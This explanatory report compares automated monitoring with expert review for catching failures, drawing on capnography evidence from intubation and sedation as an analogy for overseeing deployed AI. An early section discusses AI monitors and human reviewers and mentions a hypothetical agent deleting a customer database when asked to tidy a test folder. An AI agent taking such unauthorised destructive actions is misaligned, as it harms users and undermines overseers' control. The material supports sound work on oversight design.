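# Automated Continuous Monitoring Versus Expert Judgement for Detecting AI Failures Early: Evidence from Anaesthesia and Ambulance Care

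## What is being compared, and the terms needed

Organisations that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn about failures in two main ways. A program can check the system's work continuously and raise an alarm, or a trained person can review some of it and notice a problem. The question is which of the two finds a failure earlier, and under what conditions.

Anaesthetists and ambulance crews have faced a version of the choice between automated monitoring and expert judgement for decades. In tracheal intubation, a clinician passes a tube through the mouth into the windpipe to deliver oxygen to a patient who cannot breathe unaided. Sometimes the tube enters the gullet instead and nobody notices. Capnography continuously measures carbon dioxide in exhaled breath and displays it on a screen as a waveform, which helps the team detect a misplaced tube without relying on what they saw or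 heard. It spread through anaesthetic practice in the late twentieth century and is now standard during general anaesthesia, according to OpenAnesthesia, a teaching site for the specialty.

The airway is a good test case because the truth is fairly easy to establish. The tube is either in the windpipe or not, and someone can look again to check, so researchers can count how often experts and instruments are wrong. Exhaled carbon dioxide is also an independent signal, meaning a measurement whose errors have different causes from the clinician's errors. AI failures are often harder to establish because two competent reviewers can disagree about whether an answer was acceptable, which limits how far results from the operating theatre apply to AI.

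### Why a tube in the gullet kills

The windpipe leads to the lungs, and the gullet, just behind it, leads to the stomach. Before intubating, clinicians commonly give drugs that make the patient unconscious and paralyse the muscles, including those that drive breathing. The patient then depends entirely on the tube for oxygen. If the tube is in the gullet, each squeeze of the ventilation bag inflates the stomach and no oxygen reaches the blood. The swollen stomach may also push its contents up and into the lungs. LITFL's online critical care reference describes this danger in its entry *Unrecognised oesophageal intubation*.

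*Preventing unrecognised oesophageal intubation* (Chrimes, Higgs and colleagues, 2022), a guideline written with seven airway societies, cites a rate of 1 in 18 for misplaced breathing tubes in emergency intubations of critically ill patients. The team usually notices and removes the tube. The lethal event is unrecognised misplaced intubation, in which the tube is outside the windpipe but the team treating the patient believes it is correctly placed. A British national audit collected nine such cases in which the tube was in the gullet. Six patients died and one suffered brain damage.

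Even skilled clinicians can misplace the tube without noticing. Chrimes and colleagues describe "glottic impersonation", in which forceful use of the laryngoscope (the blade that holds the tongue aside) turns the edges of the gullet's opening pale, so that it resembles the entrance to the windpipe. A clinician who mistakes one for the other believes they watched the tube go in correctly.

Pulse oximetry, which measures blood oxygen saturation through the skin, gives a late warning. Clinicians normally fill the lungs with oxygen before they intubate, and that reserve can sustain the patient for a while without ventilation. A normal saturation just after intubation is therefore weak evidence that the tube is in the right place, and Chrimes and colleagues advise teams to disregard it when they cannot detect exhaled carbon dioxide.

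### What exhaled carbon dioxide shows

Cells produce carbon dioxide as they use oxygen. The blood carries it to the lungs, and breathing out removes it. Carbon dioxide appears at the mouth breath after breath only if all of this is happening, so measuring it gives information about circulation as well as breathing. *Physiology-Guided Resuscitation*, a review of monitoring during cardiac arrest, explains that the exhaled level drops sharply when the heart stops because blood no longer delivers carbon dioxide to the lungs. When the tube is in the gullet, the blood may still be delivering the gas to the lungs, but the tube does not connect to them.

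A capnograph detects carbon dioxide with infrared light. The gas absorbs light at a wavelength of about 4.26 micrometres, and a sample containing more of it absorbs more light. Some instruments hold the sensor in the airway. Others draw a small stream of gas down a thin tube to an analyser. This method adds a short delay, but it can be used in patients who have no breathing tube.

The waveform for a normal breath starts near zero, because the first gas out comes from the airways, which don't exchange gas with the blood. It climbs steeply as gas from the air sacs arrives, flattens into a plateau, and falls back to zero when the patient breathes in. The level at the end of the breath out is called the end-tidal carbon dioxide. *Use of Capnography in Emergency Medicine and Prehospital Critical Care* (Galvagno and Kodali) gives its normal value as about 35 to 37 millimetres of mercury, or 5%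 of the exhaled gas. When a patient breathes too slowly or too shallowly to clear carbon dioxide, which is called hypoventilation, the end-tidal level typically rises while the oxygen saturation may still look normal. If breathing stops, the waveform disappears. A patient breathing twelve times a minute produces a new reading every five seconds.

The trace still needs interpretation. OpenAnesthesia's possible causes for its sudden loss include a disconnected circuit, a misplaced tube, cardiac arrest and a massive clot in the lungs. The presence of carbon dioxide can also mislead, because it can come from the stomach after a recent fizzy drink. Chrimes and colleagues therefore ask for "sustained exhaled carbon dioxide", which has four conditions: the trace rises on breathing out and falls on breathing in; its height holds steady or grows over at least seven breaths; its peak is more than 1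 kilopascal (7.5 millimetres of mercury) above baseline; and the reading makes sense for the patient. An instrument can check the first three conditions, but a clinician has to judge the fourth.

In *Combining Anatomical, Clinical, and Physiological Signs in Confirming Correct Tracheal Tube Placement*, El-Boghdadly and Pandit (2025) argue that the thresholds of seven breaths and 1 kilopascal lack good evidence, and that a missing trace is much better evidence of a misplaced tube than a present trace is of a correct one. They cite a trial in which anaesthetists deliberately left the tip of the tube in the throat, short of the windpipe, and still detected carbon dioxide in most patients. That trial required only three breaths, so it does not directly refute a seven-breath rule. According to the guideline, too, a sustained trace cannot rule out a tube lying above the vocal cords. Both sides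 agree that a flat trace requires an urgent response, which is the most important point for detecting failure.

### Failures of deployed AI systems, and who looks for them

A deployed AI system is one that people are using for real work. It can fail by producing a wrong output, such as a customer-service chatbot quoting a refund rule that the company does not have. It can also give a degraded service, for example when a faulty update makes an assistant take a minute to answer questions that it used to answer in seconds. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software, can also fail by taking an action that nobody authorised, such as deleting a customer database when told to tidy up a test folder.

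An automated monitor checks a stream of measurements or outputs by itself and raises a flag when a rule or model marks something as wrong. In medicine the flag is an alarm. For AI systems the monitor can be as simple as a counter of error messages or as complex as a second language model that checks the first one's output. A human reviewer reads outputs, user complaints or records of an agent's actions, and judges whether the system behaved acceptably. Reviewers can recognise a failure that no one wrote a rule for, but they are slow and see only a small part of what happens on a busy system.

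Unaided expert judgement means detection by a trained person using direct observation, without the automated monitor under test. To check a breathing tube this way, a clinician watches the chest rise and listens with a stethoscope. The capnograph only partly meets the definition of an automated monitor just given. It takes measurements and can sound an alarm by itself, but a person still has to work out why the trace went flat and decide whether to remove the tube.

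### Measuring detection

Suppose an AI system handles 10,000 conversations in a day, 100 of them are failures, and an automated monitor checks every conversation. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Real failure | Not a failure | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the monitor detects, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-failures that it leaves unflagged, here 9,405 out of 9,900, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are real failures, here 90 out of 585, or about 15%. More than five out of six flags are therefore false alarms, even though sensitivity and specificity are both high.

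Altman and Bland (1994) point out in *Statistics Notes* that sensitivity and specificity do not give the probability that a test result is right. That probability also depends on how common the condition is. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that positive predictive value falls as a disease becomes rarer, even if the test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. With 10 failures in the day instead of 100, the same monitor would raise about 9 true flags and 500 false ones, and its positive predictive value would drop below 2%. Serious failures are usually rare in medicine, and we hope in AI, so this situation is normal for a monitor.

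Coverage is the share of cases or activity that a monitor or reviewer examines. The monitor in the table has a coverage of 100%. A person who reads 200 of the 10,000 conversations has a coverage of 2%. If she picks them at random, they will include, on average, 2 of the 100 failures, and she will miss the other 98 however good her judgement is. For a random sample, the expected share of all failures found is coverage multiplied by sensitivity within the examined cases. A reviewer who starts from user complaints should find a larger share, because failures are more common in the conversations users complain about.

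Lead time is how much earlier one method detects a failure than another. *End-tidal capnographic monitoring to detect apnea episodes during flexible bronchoscopy under sedation* measured the time between a patient's airflow stopping and their oxygen saturation falling by at least 4% from its baseline. It counted a pause as apnoea (an absence of breathing) only if it lasted more than ten seconds. An alarm that applied the same rule would have to wait out those ten seconds, so its lead over the oximeter would be shorter than the measured gap. Lead time exists only for failures that both methods eventually detect, so a monitor with a long lead time could still miss half of all failures.

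Authors differ over what counts as a positive result, which changes what sensitivity and specificity mean. Galvagno and Kodali count a correctly placed tube as the positive, and report that carbon dioxide detectors have a sensitivity of 20 to 100% and a specificity of 97 to 100%. When the aim is to find failures, the positive must be a misplaced tube, so sensitivity becomes 97 to 100% and specificity 20 to 100%. The detectors therefore miss very few misplaced tubes, but in some studies they wrongly flag many correctly placed ones. One reason is cardiac arrest, during which a correctly placed tube may yield too little carbon dioxide to detect.

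### Replacement, add-on and triage

The question "Does the monitor beat the expert?" can mean several things. In *Comparative accuracy*, Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues (2006) argue that researchers should decide what role a new medical test will play before they design a study of it. They distinguish three roles, which are replacement, add-on and triage. These categories fit monitors reasonably well.

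A replacement comparison tests the monitor alone against the expert alone. Researchers have to test both on the same cases, or on comparable groups of cases, and check both sets of results against the same standard of truth. Bossuyt and colleagues recommend a randomised trial when the two tests would interfere with each other. This applies to capnography, because a clinician who can see the trace is no longer judging unaided. Hiding the screen avoids the interference but raises an ethical problem, because somebody has to step in when the hidden trace goes flat.

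An add-on comparison tests the expert with the monitor against the expert without it. If the team acts when either the clinician or the capnograph indicates a possible problem, sensitivity can only rise, and specificity usually falls. The patient's outcome depends on more than detection. *Capnography monitoring during procedural sedation and analgesia* (Conway, Douglas and Sutherland, 2015) states the hypothesis behind such studies, which is that capnography identifies failing breathing earlier, the clinician then changes the treatment, and the change prevents a shortage of oxygen. If a trial finds no benefit, the monitor may have missed the problem, the clinician may not have acted on the warning, or the clinician might have noticed the problem in time without the monitor.

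In triage, the monitor checks every case and an expert reviews only those it flags. Bossuyt and colleagues give the example of the Ottawa ankle rules, a short checklist for injured ankles; patients who test negative on it do not need an X-ray. In the table above, the reviewer would have 585 conversations to read instead of 10,000, but no chance of finding the 10 unflagged failures. That is a loss if the reviewer already reads everything, but a large gain if the reviewer has time for only 200 conversations, since 200 flagged conversations would contain about 31 failures and 200 random ones about 2.

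Most capnography studies make the add-on comparison. Cochrane's *Use of capnography in emergency department patients being sedated for procedures* (2017) included only trials that compared capnography plus standard monitoring with standard monitoring alone, and found three, with 1,272 patients in total. *Meta-analysis of detection of respiratory events during procedural sedation* (Waugh, Khodneva and Epps, 2011) made the same comparison using five American studies. The main ambulance study of misplaced tubes likewise compared patients whose crews used continuous capnography with patients whose crews did not. Trained people looked after the patients in both groups, and in the Cochrane trials even the group without capnography had a pulse oximeter, which is also an automated monitor. Such results can show that clinicians do better with a capnograph, but not that a capnograph could replace the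 clinician, so they are not evidence that software should take over from human reviewers of AI.

A few studies come closer to testing monitoring as a replacement for clinical judgement. BestBETs, a collection of short evidence summaries for emergency medicine, describes a 2007 study of 125 children who received the sedative propofol. Five of them stopped breathing, and capnography detected all five before pulse oximetry or clinical examination did. The study compares instrument and observer directly in the same patients, but it includes only five events and concerns only detection.

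El-Boghdadly and Pandit describe a death that shows what can happen when the instrument's reading overrides all other evidence. A faulty monitor showed no carbon dioxide, so the team removed the tube, apparently in line with the guideline, and the patient died as a result. They conclude that clinicians should combine the carbon dioxide trace with a direct look at the tube and with signs from the chest. Chrimes and colleagues accept that their rule will lead teams to remove some correctly placed tubes, because this usually does little harm, while leaving a tube in the gullet is catastrophic. They also advise teams to confirm that the carbon dioxide detector works before the patient loses consciousness.

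## Finding a misplaced breathing tube with and without carbon dioxide monitoring

A clinician can check the position of a newly placed breathing tube with only a stethoscope. The usual checks are to watch the tube go between the vocal cords, watch the chest rise, listen over the lungs and stomach, and look for mist inside the tube when the patient breathes out. Ambulance crews relied on these signs for decades, but all of them can seem normal while the tube is in the gullet.

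### How the unaided checks mislead

Seeing the tube pass between the vocal cords is often enough to confirm that it is in the right place. But the view can be poor, the opening of the gullet can resemble the larynx, and the tube can slip out as the operator withdraws the stiff guide inside it. Chrimes and colleagues therefore ask operators to check, before removing the laryngoscope, that the tube lies between the cords and in front of the arytenoids, the small cartilages at the back of the larynx. In the cases of unrecognised gullet placement that they reviewed, the clinician who had placed the tube never found the error by looking again, but someone else often did. The first clinician presumably had the same expectation both times, so the second look was not an independent check.

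Listening can mislead because the gullet runs through the chest close to the lungs, and air rushing down it can sound like air entering them. Mist forms in a misplaced tube because gas returning from the stomach is also warm and damp. An inflating stomach can also lift the chest wall. *Clinical tests for confirming tracheal intubation or excluding oesophageal intubation* (Hansel, Law and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies that compared such signs with a more reliable method, usually capnography or a direct look. It also covered the oesophageal detector device, a bulb or syringe that sucks on the end of the tube. The stiff windpipe stays open under suction and lets gas return, while the soft gullet collapses and blocks the flow.

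| Check | Studies (participants) | Gullet tubes passed as correct | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mist in the tube | 3 (115) | 69% | 43 to 87% |
| Listening over the lungs | 3 (217) | 14% | 8 to 23% |
| Listening over the lungs and stomach | 4 (506) | 18% | 8 to 36% |
| Oesophageal detector device | 25 (3,024) | 5% | 2 to 9% |

Mist is close to useless for detecting a misplaced tube. Listening is much better, but it still misses about one in seven tubes placed in the gullet, which makes it a poor safeguard against an error that can kill within minutes. The review found only one study of chest rise, perhaps the most familiar sign, and that study was not done in humans.

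Four of the review's authors also wrote the 2022 guideline, which had already told clinicians not to use examination to rule out a tube in the gullet. The pooled 14% is a better guide to how often listening fails than the guideline's own evidence. In every case its authors reviewed in which someone had listened to the lungs, that person reported breath sounds. But they found those cases through news reports and coroners, and if listening had exposed the mistake, there would usually have been no death and no report.

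Several reassuring signs together may be weaker evidence than they seem. Anderson, Sunga and Sadosty (2015), in *Esophageal Intubation of an Infant*, describe a 68-day-old baby, born prematurely, whose breathing tube was in the gullet. The doctors heard breath sounds on both sides and saw condensation in the tube. The baby's oxygen level and circulation were stable. Even the simplest sort of carbon dioxide detector turned from purple to yellow, as it does when the gas reaches it. A chest X-ray showed the tube's real position.

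### Listening and capnography in the same patients

The fairest comparison applies both methods to the same tubes and checks the results against a third method. BestBETs lists a 2004 Slovenian study that did this in 81 patients with severe head injury or multiple injuries, whom crews intubated before arrival at hospital. A second look with the laryngoscope established where each tube was. Listening had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 66%, while capnography scored 100% on both. The study counted a correct placement as the positive result, so the 66% means that listening caught about two thirds of the tubes in the gullet and passed the rest as correct.

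That two-thirds figure is based on very few patients. BestBETs also reports a positive predictive value of 94% for listening, which would imply about a dozen tubes in the gullet among the 81. The negative predictive value it reports, 6%, is inconsistent with the other three figures and is probably a misprint. The ranking of the two methods is believable, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

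*Comparison of three different methods to confirm tracheal tube placement* (Grmec, 2002), a larger study by the same Slovenian investigator, covered 345 adults over four years. Emergency physicians passed the tube, listened, read the carbon dioxide level as a number (capnometry), examined the waveform (capnography), and finally looked again with a laryngoscope. Nine tubes were in the gullet. Among the 99 patients whose hearts were beating, listening had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 83%, while both carbon dioxide methods had 100% on each measure. Because this group had at most nine gullet tubes, a specificity of 83% must mean that listening identified five out of six and missed one. The waveform identified all nine correctly, but with so few cases, that result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 66%.

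Other figures are less favourable to the monitor. *Confirmatory methods for endotracheal tube placement in out-of-hospital settings*, a systematic review, includes a 2015 study in which capnography again scored 100% for both sensitivity and specificity, while listening scored 100% for sensitivity and 90% for specificity. But *Detecting cervical esophagus with ultrasound on healthy voluntaries* cites 93% sensitivity and 97% specificity for capnography across emergency patients of all kinds, against 94% and 83% for listening. On those numbers, the monitor is better than a stethoscope at detecting tubes in the gullet but no better at recognising correctly placed ones.

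Unlike the evidence above, a study of newborns shows which method is quicker. In 27 delivery-room intubations, 11 of which ended in the gullet, an investigator read a hand-held carbon dioxide monitor while the team treating the baby judged the tube's position without seeing the readings. BestBETs' *Should carbon dioxide detectors be used to check correct placement* reports that recognising a gullet tube took 9 seconds with the monitor (4 to 17) and 30 seconds by clinical judgement (25 to 111), a difference of about 20 seconds. Because the team could not see the readings, this is one of the few real tests of monitor against clinician, though it included few gullet tubes and newborns are a special case.

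### How often ambulance crews miss a misplaced tube

Paramedics work in noise and poor light, often on patients in cardiac arrest, so their unaided checks could well be less accurate than those in controlled studies. In *Misplaced endotracheal tubes by paramedics in an urban emergency medical services system*, Katz and Falk (2001) report an eight-month study at a hospital in Orlando, Florida. Emergency physicians checked the tube of each patient who arrived already intubated, using a stethoscope, a carbon dioxide reading and, in 63% of cases, a laryngoscope. Of 108 tubes, 27 were in the wrong place. Eighteen were in the gullet, and 10 of those patients died in the emergency department. The other nine had their tips in the throat above the vocal cords, and three of those patients also died in the department.

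If anything, 25% is an undercount. BestBETs notes that before the patients were enrolled, physicians removed four more tubes they suspected were misplaced. The physicians also did not always look directly at the tube's position when they had a carbon dioxide reading and heard breath sounds on both sides, so they could have mistaken a tube just above the vocal cords for a correctly placed one.

Most earlier American surveys had reported much lower rates, between 0.4% and 8%. Few had set out to count missed errors or had hospital physicians check every tube by a fixed procedure. Surveys that did so after Katz and Falk found rates of 7% and 10%. NEJM Clinician reports that physicians who checked 132 patients at two emergency departments in New York found 11 tubes in the gullet, and that only one of those 11 patients survived to leave hospital.

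Physicians also miss tubes placed in the gullet. In *The out-of-hospital esophageal and endobronchial intubations performed by emergency physicians*, Timmermann and colleagues (2007) followed 149 consecutive intubations in Germany over five years. Surgeons, anaesthetists and internists from local hospitals placed the tubes. They confirmed the position by listening and watching the chest and used no device, according to NEJM Clinician's account of the study. A more experienced physician then arrived by air and checked each tube with a laryngoscope, a carbon dioxide detector, an oesophageal detector device and an examination. Ten tubes (6.7%) were in the gullet. Because a physician had accepted all ten, this is about as clean a measure of unaided expert judgement as the ambulance literature offers.

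The second physician corrected all ten at the scene, but seven of the patients died within a day. They were already gravely ill or injured, so the study cannot show how many deaths the tubes caused. It also found 16 tubes pushed too far, into the right main bronchus, where they ventilate only one lung. A carbon dioxide monitor would be expected to flag the first ten tubes but not these 16, because one ventilated lung still gives off carbon dioxide.

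### The Orlando comparison of monitored and unmonitored patients

The study most often cited for continuous monitoring came from the same Orlando hospital a few years after Katz and Falk collected their data, and Falk co-wrote it. In *The Effectiveness of Out-of-Hospital Use of Continuous End-Tidal Carbon Dioxide Monitoring*, Silvestri, Ralls and colleagues (2005) recorded patients who arrived between March and December 2002 from an eleven-county region with about 50 ambulance agencies. The state did not require ambulances to carry capnographs, but some agencies had bought them and required their use.

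Of 248 patients who had needed help with their airway, 153 arrived with a breathing tube in place. Emergency physicians used a standard procedure to check the position of each tube. Crews had used continuous carbon dioxide monitoring in 93 of these patients, and none had a misplaced tube that had gone unrecognised (95% interval 0 to 4%). Of the 60 patients without continuous monitoring, 14 had one (23.3%, 95% interval 13.4 to 36.0%). Thirteen of those tubes were in the gullet and one was in the throat.

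Nine of the 13 patients with a tube in the gullet died, two survived with severe brain damage, and two went home neurologically intact. All nine who arrived not breathing died, while the four who were breathing for themselves survived, as did the patient whose tube was in the throat. Most of those who died were trauma patients, so some may have died of their injuries regardless of where the tube was.

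The next table compares these results with those of the other surveys, and counts only tubes in the gullet. It includes a Dutch study, *The impact of video laryngoscopy on the first-pass success rate*, in which helicopter physicians took over patients whom ambulance nurses had already intubated.

| Study | Who placed the tube | Tubes checked | Unnoticed in the gullet |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Katz and Falk | Paramedics, Florida | 108 | 18 (16.7%) |
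| New York survey in NEJM Clinician | Paramedics | 132 | 11 (8.3%) |
| Timmermann and colleagues | Physicians, Germany | 149 | 10 (6.7%) |
| *The impact of video laryngoscopy* | Nurses, Netherlands | 246 | 42 (17.1%) |
| Silvestri and colleagues, no continuous monitoring | Paramedics, Florida | 60 | 13 (21.7%) |
| Silvestri and colleagues, continuous monitoring | Paramedics, Florida | 93 | 0 |

### Did the monitor make the difference?

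Chance is very unlikely to explain the Orlando result. If the 14 errors had fallen at random among the 153 patients, the probability of all 14 being in the unmonitored group would have been less than one in a million. The paper also gives an odds ratio of 28.6, but that number depends on a statistical adjustment, because the raw ratio is infinite when one group has no errors. The plain percentages are more informative.

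Bias is harder to dismiss, because nobody assigned the monitors at random. Silvestri and colleagues thought it would be unethical to withhold a device that was already standard in operating theatres. Paramedics decided whether to attach it, sometimes under an agency rule. An agency that buys capnographs and requires their use may also train its staff better, secure tubes more firmly and limit the number of attempts. Silvestri and colleagues recorded none of this. They did establish that 14 different paramedics from seven agencies had placed the 14 misplaced tubes, so one or two incompetent people cannot explain the result.

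The mix of patients probably doesn't explain the difference, because the monitored patients seem, if anything, to have been harder to intubate correctly. On arrival, 37% of them were in cardiac arrest, compared with 28% of the unmonitored patients. Among the Dutch patients, nurses had left the tube in the gullet in 32% of cardiac arrests after injury and 16% of those from medical causes, but in fewer than 5% of patients who were not in cardiac arrest.

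The earlier survey at the same hospital gives a rough test of whether careful crews account for the result. If the monitor had no effect, and the crews who used it were simply those who never left a tube in the wrong place, the region's overall rate of misplaced tubes should have stayed near the 25% that Katz and Falk found, with the errors concentrated among crews without monitors. Instead, the overall rate fell to 9%, and the rate without monitoring was about the same as the earlier rate for all crews. An effective monitor would produce this pattern, but so would a general improvement in training among the agencies that bought monitors. Katz and Falk's alarming finding might well have prompted both.

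Hospital staff recorded whether a monitor was attached when the patient arrived, but they relied on the paramedics' account of whether one was used during the journey. A crew that mistook a flat trace for an equipment fault and removed the monitor could therefore have been counted as unmonitored, which would make monitoring look more effective than it was. The study also excluded patients who died before reaching hospital and those who arrived on a bag and mask without a tube. Some of those on a mask may have had a misplaced tube that the crew removed after the monitor showed no carbon dioxide. Because the researchers could not count errors that crews caught and corrected, the study cannot show whether monitored crews misplaced fewer tubes or noticed more of the misplaced ones.

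The paper discloses that one author was a consultant to a capnograph manufacturer. The journal's editors added that the effect on patients' outcomes "remains uncertain". It is reasonable to conclude that continuous monitoring prevents many unrecognised misplacements. The difference between 23% and zero probably overstates how many, because it also includes the effect of everything else those crews did well.

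### One check or continuous checking

For two of the 14 patients with misplaced tubes, paramedics had attached a colour-change carbon dioxide detector at the scene and seen the colour that indicates correct placement, but they did not monitor continuously on the way to hospital. Both patients, a boy of 15 and a man of 36, arrived with the tube in the gullet. The man died and the boy survived with severe brain damage. Silvestri and colleagues counted both as unmonitored, so they compared continuous monitoring with a group in which some patients had no carbon dioxide test and others had a single one.

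The tube may have been in the windpipe at first and come out later, in which case the detector was right when the crew looked at it. Or the tube may have been in the gullet throughout, and carbon dioxide already in the stomach changed the detector's colour, as may have happened with the baby described by Anderson and colleagues. The study cannot show which happened. A single reading gives no warning of either problem, but continuous monitoring should help with both, because the trace disappears when a tube comes out and fades after a few breaths as the carbon dioxide in the stomach runs low.

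Tubes sometimes move after placement. Chrimes and colleagues say children and patients receiving chest compressions are particularly at risk, and ask teams to reconfirm the trace whenever the patient changes position, the tube shifts, the airway pressure jumps or the oxygen saturation falls. Guyther (2025), summarising research for emergency physicians, reports rates of unplanned tube removal from 0 to 25% among patients intubated before hospital, and identifies the handover from ambulance to hospital as one point when it happens.

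A survey of 208 ambulance intubations, which BestBETs also summarises, suggests that verification devices in general help less than the Orlando figures imply. Physicians found 3 misplaced tubes (3.2%) where paramedics had used a device and 9 (7.8%) where they had not, but chance could easily explain the difference. Knowing that they were being studied may also have made all the crews more careful. Three misplaced tubes went undetected despite the use of a device, whereas none did under continuous monitoring in Orlando. Two patients and one inconclusive survey are weak evidence that continuous checking is better than a single check. The stronger argument is that a test done once cannot detect a tube that moves afterwards.

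### When the monitor is wrong

A carbon dioxide monitor can give false reassurance when a breathing tube is misplaced. Besides fizzy drinks, Chrimes and colleagues list other possible sources of carbon dioxide in the stomach: antacids, gas pumped in during an endoscopy, long ventilation through a face mask and a bystander's rescue breaths. Squeezing the bag then brings some of this gas back up the tube. The stomach holds a limited amount, so the readings fall from breath to breath, whereas the blood keeps supplying carbon dioxide to the lungs.

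A tube that stops short of the windpipe is harder to catch than one in the gullet. In Katz and Falk's survey, 17 of the 18 tubes in the gullet gave no carbon dioxide reading on arrival. The exception was in a patient who was still breathing and whose tube had gone in through the nose. But five of the nine tubes lying above the vocal cords did give a reading, so a test for the mere presence of carbon dioxide would have passed 6 of the 27 misplaced tubes. El-Boghdadly and Pandit (2025) explain in *In Response*, a reply to critics of their editorial, that the position of the tube and the ventilation of the lungs are different things, and that carbon dioxide is evidence of ventilation. A tube above the cords may ventilate the lungs well enough for now, but it could slide into the gullet at any time.

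False alarms come mostly from cardiac arrest, which lowers the carbon dioxide reading even when the tube is correctly placed. Grmec found that in patients whose hearts had stopped, the numerical reading alone identified only 88% of correctly placed tubes, while the waveform identified all of them. BestBETs reports that in Katz and Falk's survey, 17.3% of cardiac arrest patients had no reading despite a tube that laryngoscopy showed was correctly placed. *Point-of-Care Ultrasound for Intubation Confirmation of COVID-19 Patients* cites studies in which monitoring may identify as few as 60 to 65% of correctly placed tubes. The figures vary widely partly because the carbon dioxide level depends on how well the team compresses the chest, and because some studies don't distinguish a low reading from a flat line. Blocked tubes, leaking sample lines and faulty monitors can also make the trace disappear.

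In cardiac arrest, the alarm's reliability depends on how common misplaced tubes are. At the Dutch rate for arrests with medical causes, 157 of 1,000 patients would have the tube in the gullet and 843 would have it correctly placed. Suppose the monitor flags all 157 misplaced tubes but confirms only 88% of the correct ones, the figure from Grmec's study, and so also flags 101 correct tubes. Its positive predictive value would then be 61%, meaning that 61% of the flagged tubes are misplaced. The misplacement rate in Grmec's study was much lower, at 9 in 345, and at that rate fewer than one in five flagged tubes would be misplaced.

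Suppose a team facing such a flag listens to the chest with a stethoscope and hears good breath sounds, which happens with about 14% of gullet tubes on the pooled figures and 94% of correct ones in Grmec's patients. If listening and the monitor err independently, the chance that the tube is in the gullet drops from 61% to about 19%. This helps explain why the specialists disagree. The stethoscope has added information, as El-Boghdadly and Pandit maintain when they ask clinicians to reconcile several kinds of evidence. But a 19% chance of a tube in the gullet is far too high to accept, so Chrimes and colleagues refuse to let examination overrule a missing trace. If removing the tube would be dangerous, they allow a repeat laryngoscopy, a flexible camera passed down the tube, ultrasound or an oesophageal detector device to overrule it temporarily. El-Boghdadly and Pandit concede that both the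 guideline and their own flowchart probably need formal testing before wide adoption.

The guideline's four conditions for "sustained exhaled carbon dioxide" guard against these errors. It requires seven breaths so that gas from the stomach has time to run out. A peak below the 1 kilopascal threshold is very unlikely with a correctly placed tube and a beating heart, so the team first checks for a pulse and, if there is none, starts or improves chest compressions. If the level stays low, the team must not attribute it to the cardiac arrest and must treat the tube as possibly misplaced. The clinician must also judge the reading, because the other conditions can be met in rare cases, such as when there is an abnormal passage between the windpipe and gullet, or when a child's tube without an inflatable cuff lies high in the gullet.

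*Confirmatory methods for endotracheal tube placement in out-of-hospital settings* reports that, in the one study that timed it, waiting for seven breaths took clinicians a further 21 seconds on average after the first reading. The delay mainly affects teams whose tube is correctly placed. A line that is flat from the start already fails the rule, so a team with a tube in the gullet usually has its warning within a breath or two. People do not always act on that warning, and some patients have died while a monitor showed no trace.

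### How much ambulance crews monitor now

Recent ambulance data cover how often crews use capnography, not how often they misplace tubes. *Adherence to strong recommendations of the German Polytrauma Guideline*, published in July 2026, used a national registry of severely injured patients. Records showed capnography after 83.9% of pre-hospital intubations in 2015, 90.1% in 2021 and 88.8% in 2022, which left about one patient in nine without recorded capnography in 2022.

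American figures are less complete. NEMSQA, a non-profit alliance that develops quality measures for ambulance services, used national records for 2023 in its *Measures Report* (2024). The research dataset lacked the fields needed to measure how often crews confirmed a tube with a waveform, but it showed that they placed the tube successfully at the first attempt in only 69.9% of cases. A failed attempt can lead to an unrecognised error, but this figure does not measure how often that happens.

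ImageTrend sells record-keeping software to ambulance services. In its customers' data, reported in *Improving EMS Airway Management*, about 77% of intubated patients were in cardiac arrest, and performance on the measure for waveform confirmation was 10% lower for them than for other patients. Missing paperwork may explain part of the gap. *Trends and variation in use of end-tidal carbon dioxide*, a large American study from June 2026, found a similar problem in hospitals, where staff treating cardiac arrests commonly tested for carbon dioxide to confirm the airway but seldom used the continuous waveform that the American Heart Association recommends. In the Dutch ambulance data, 39 of the 42 unnoticed tubes misplaced in the gullet were in patients in cardiac arrest.

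## Finding slow or stopped breathing in sedated patients

When a breathing tube is in the gullet, the capnograph trace is usually flat from the start. A sedated patient's breathing fails over seconds or minutes, so researchers can measure how much earlier the capnograph shows the problem than the oximeter does or the staff notice it. They have also tested whether the extra time keeps patients' oxygen up, using randomised trials, which the Orlando researchers thought unethical for their own study.

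Doctors sedate people for unpleasant procedures such as endoscopy, in which they pass a camera into the gut. Under moderate sedation a patient still responds to a voice or a touch, while deep sedation is close to general anaesthesia. Doctors commonly use midazolam for moderate sedation, often with an opioid painkiller. Propofol works faster but has no antidote, and an excessive dose is only slightly larger than a useful one. These drugs can weaken the urge to breathe and relax the throat until it closes. The capnograph samples the patient's breath through a thin line under the nose, which can also supply oxygen.

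### Why the oxygen reading changes late

Breathing problems in sedated patients begin with slower breaths, shallower breaths or a blocked throat. According to NEJM Clinician, end-tidal carbon dioxide rises when a patient takes too few breaths but falls when the breaths are too shallow, because gas from the airways dilutes the small amount coming from the air sacs. A monitor that alerted only to high readings would miss shallow breathing, so researchers usually also count a marked fall or a lost trace.

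After a patient stops breathing, the oxygen in their blood falls, but the oximeter hardly shows it at first. This is because haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, stays almost saturated over a wide range of oxygen pressures, then loses its oxygen steeply as the pressure falls further. Brady, Iohom and colleagues (2017) warn in *Microstream capnography during conscious sedation with midazolam for oral surgery* that saturation drops very rapidly once it reaches about 92% in a patient who is not breathing.

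Extra oxygen delays the fall further. A standard equation in physiology gives the approximate pressure of oxygen in the air sacs at sea level, in millimetres of mercury:

oxygen pressure = 713 × F − (carbon dioxide pressure ÷ 0.8)

Here F is the fraction of oxygen in the gas the patient breathes in. If breathing halves, the carbon dioxide pressure eventually doubles from 40 to 80. On room air, where F is 0.21, the oxygen pressure then falls from about 100 to 50, and saturation settles near 85%. On 30% oxygen, roughly what a nasal cannula provides, the pressure falls only from 164 to 114, and saturation stays near 98%. The oximeter would therefore flag only the patient on room air. If breathing stops completely, saturation falls in both patients, but later in the one whose lungs hold more oxygen. The capnograph responds at the same speed in both, so extra oxygen lengthens its lead over the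 oximeter.

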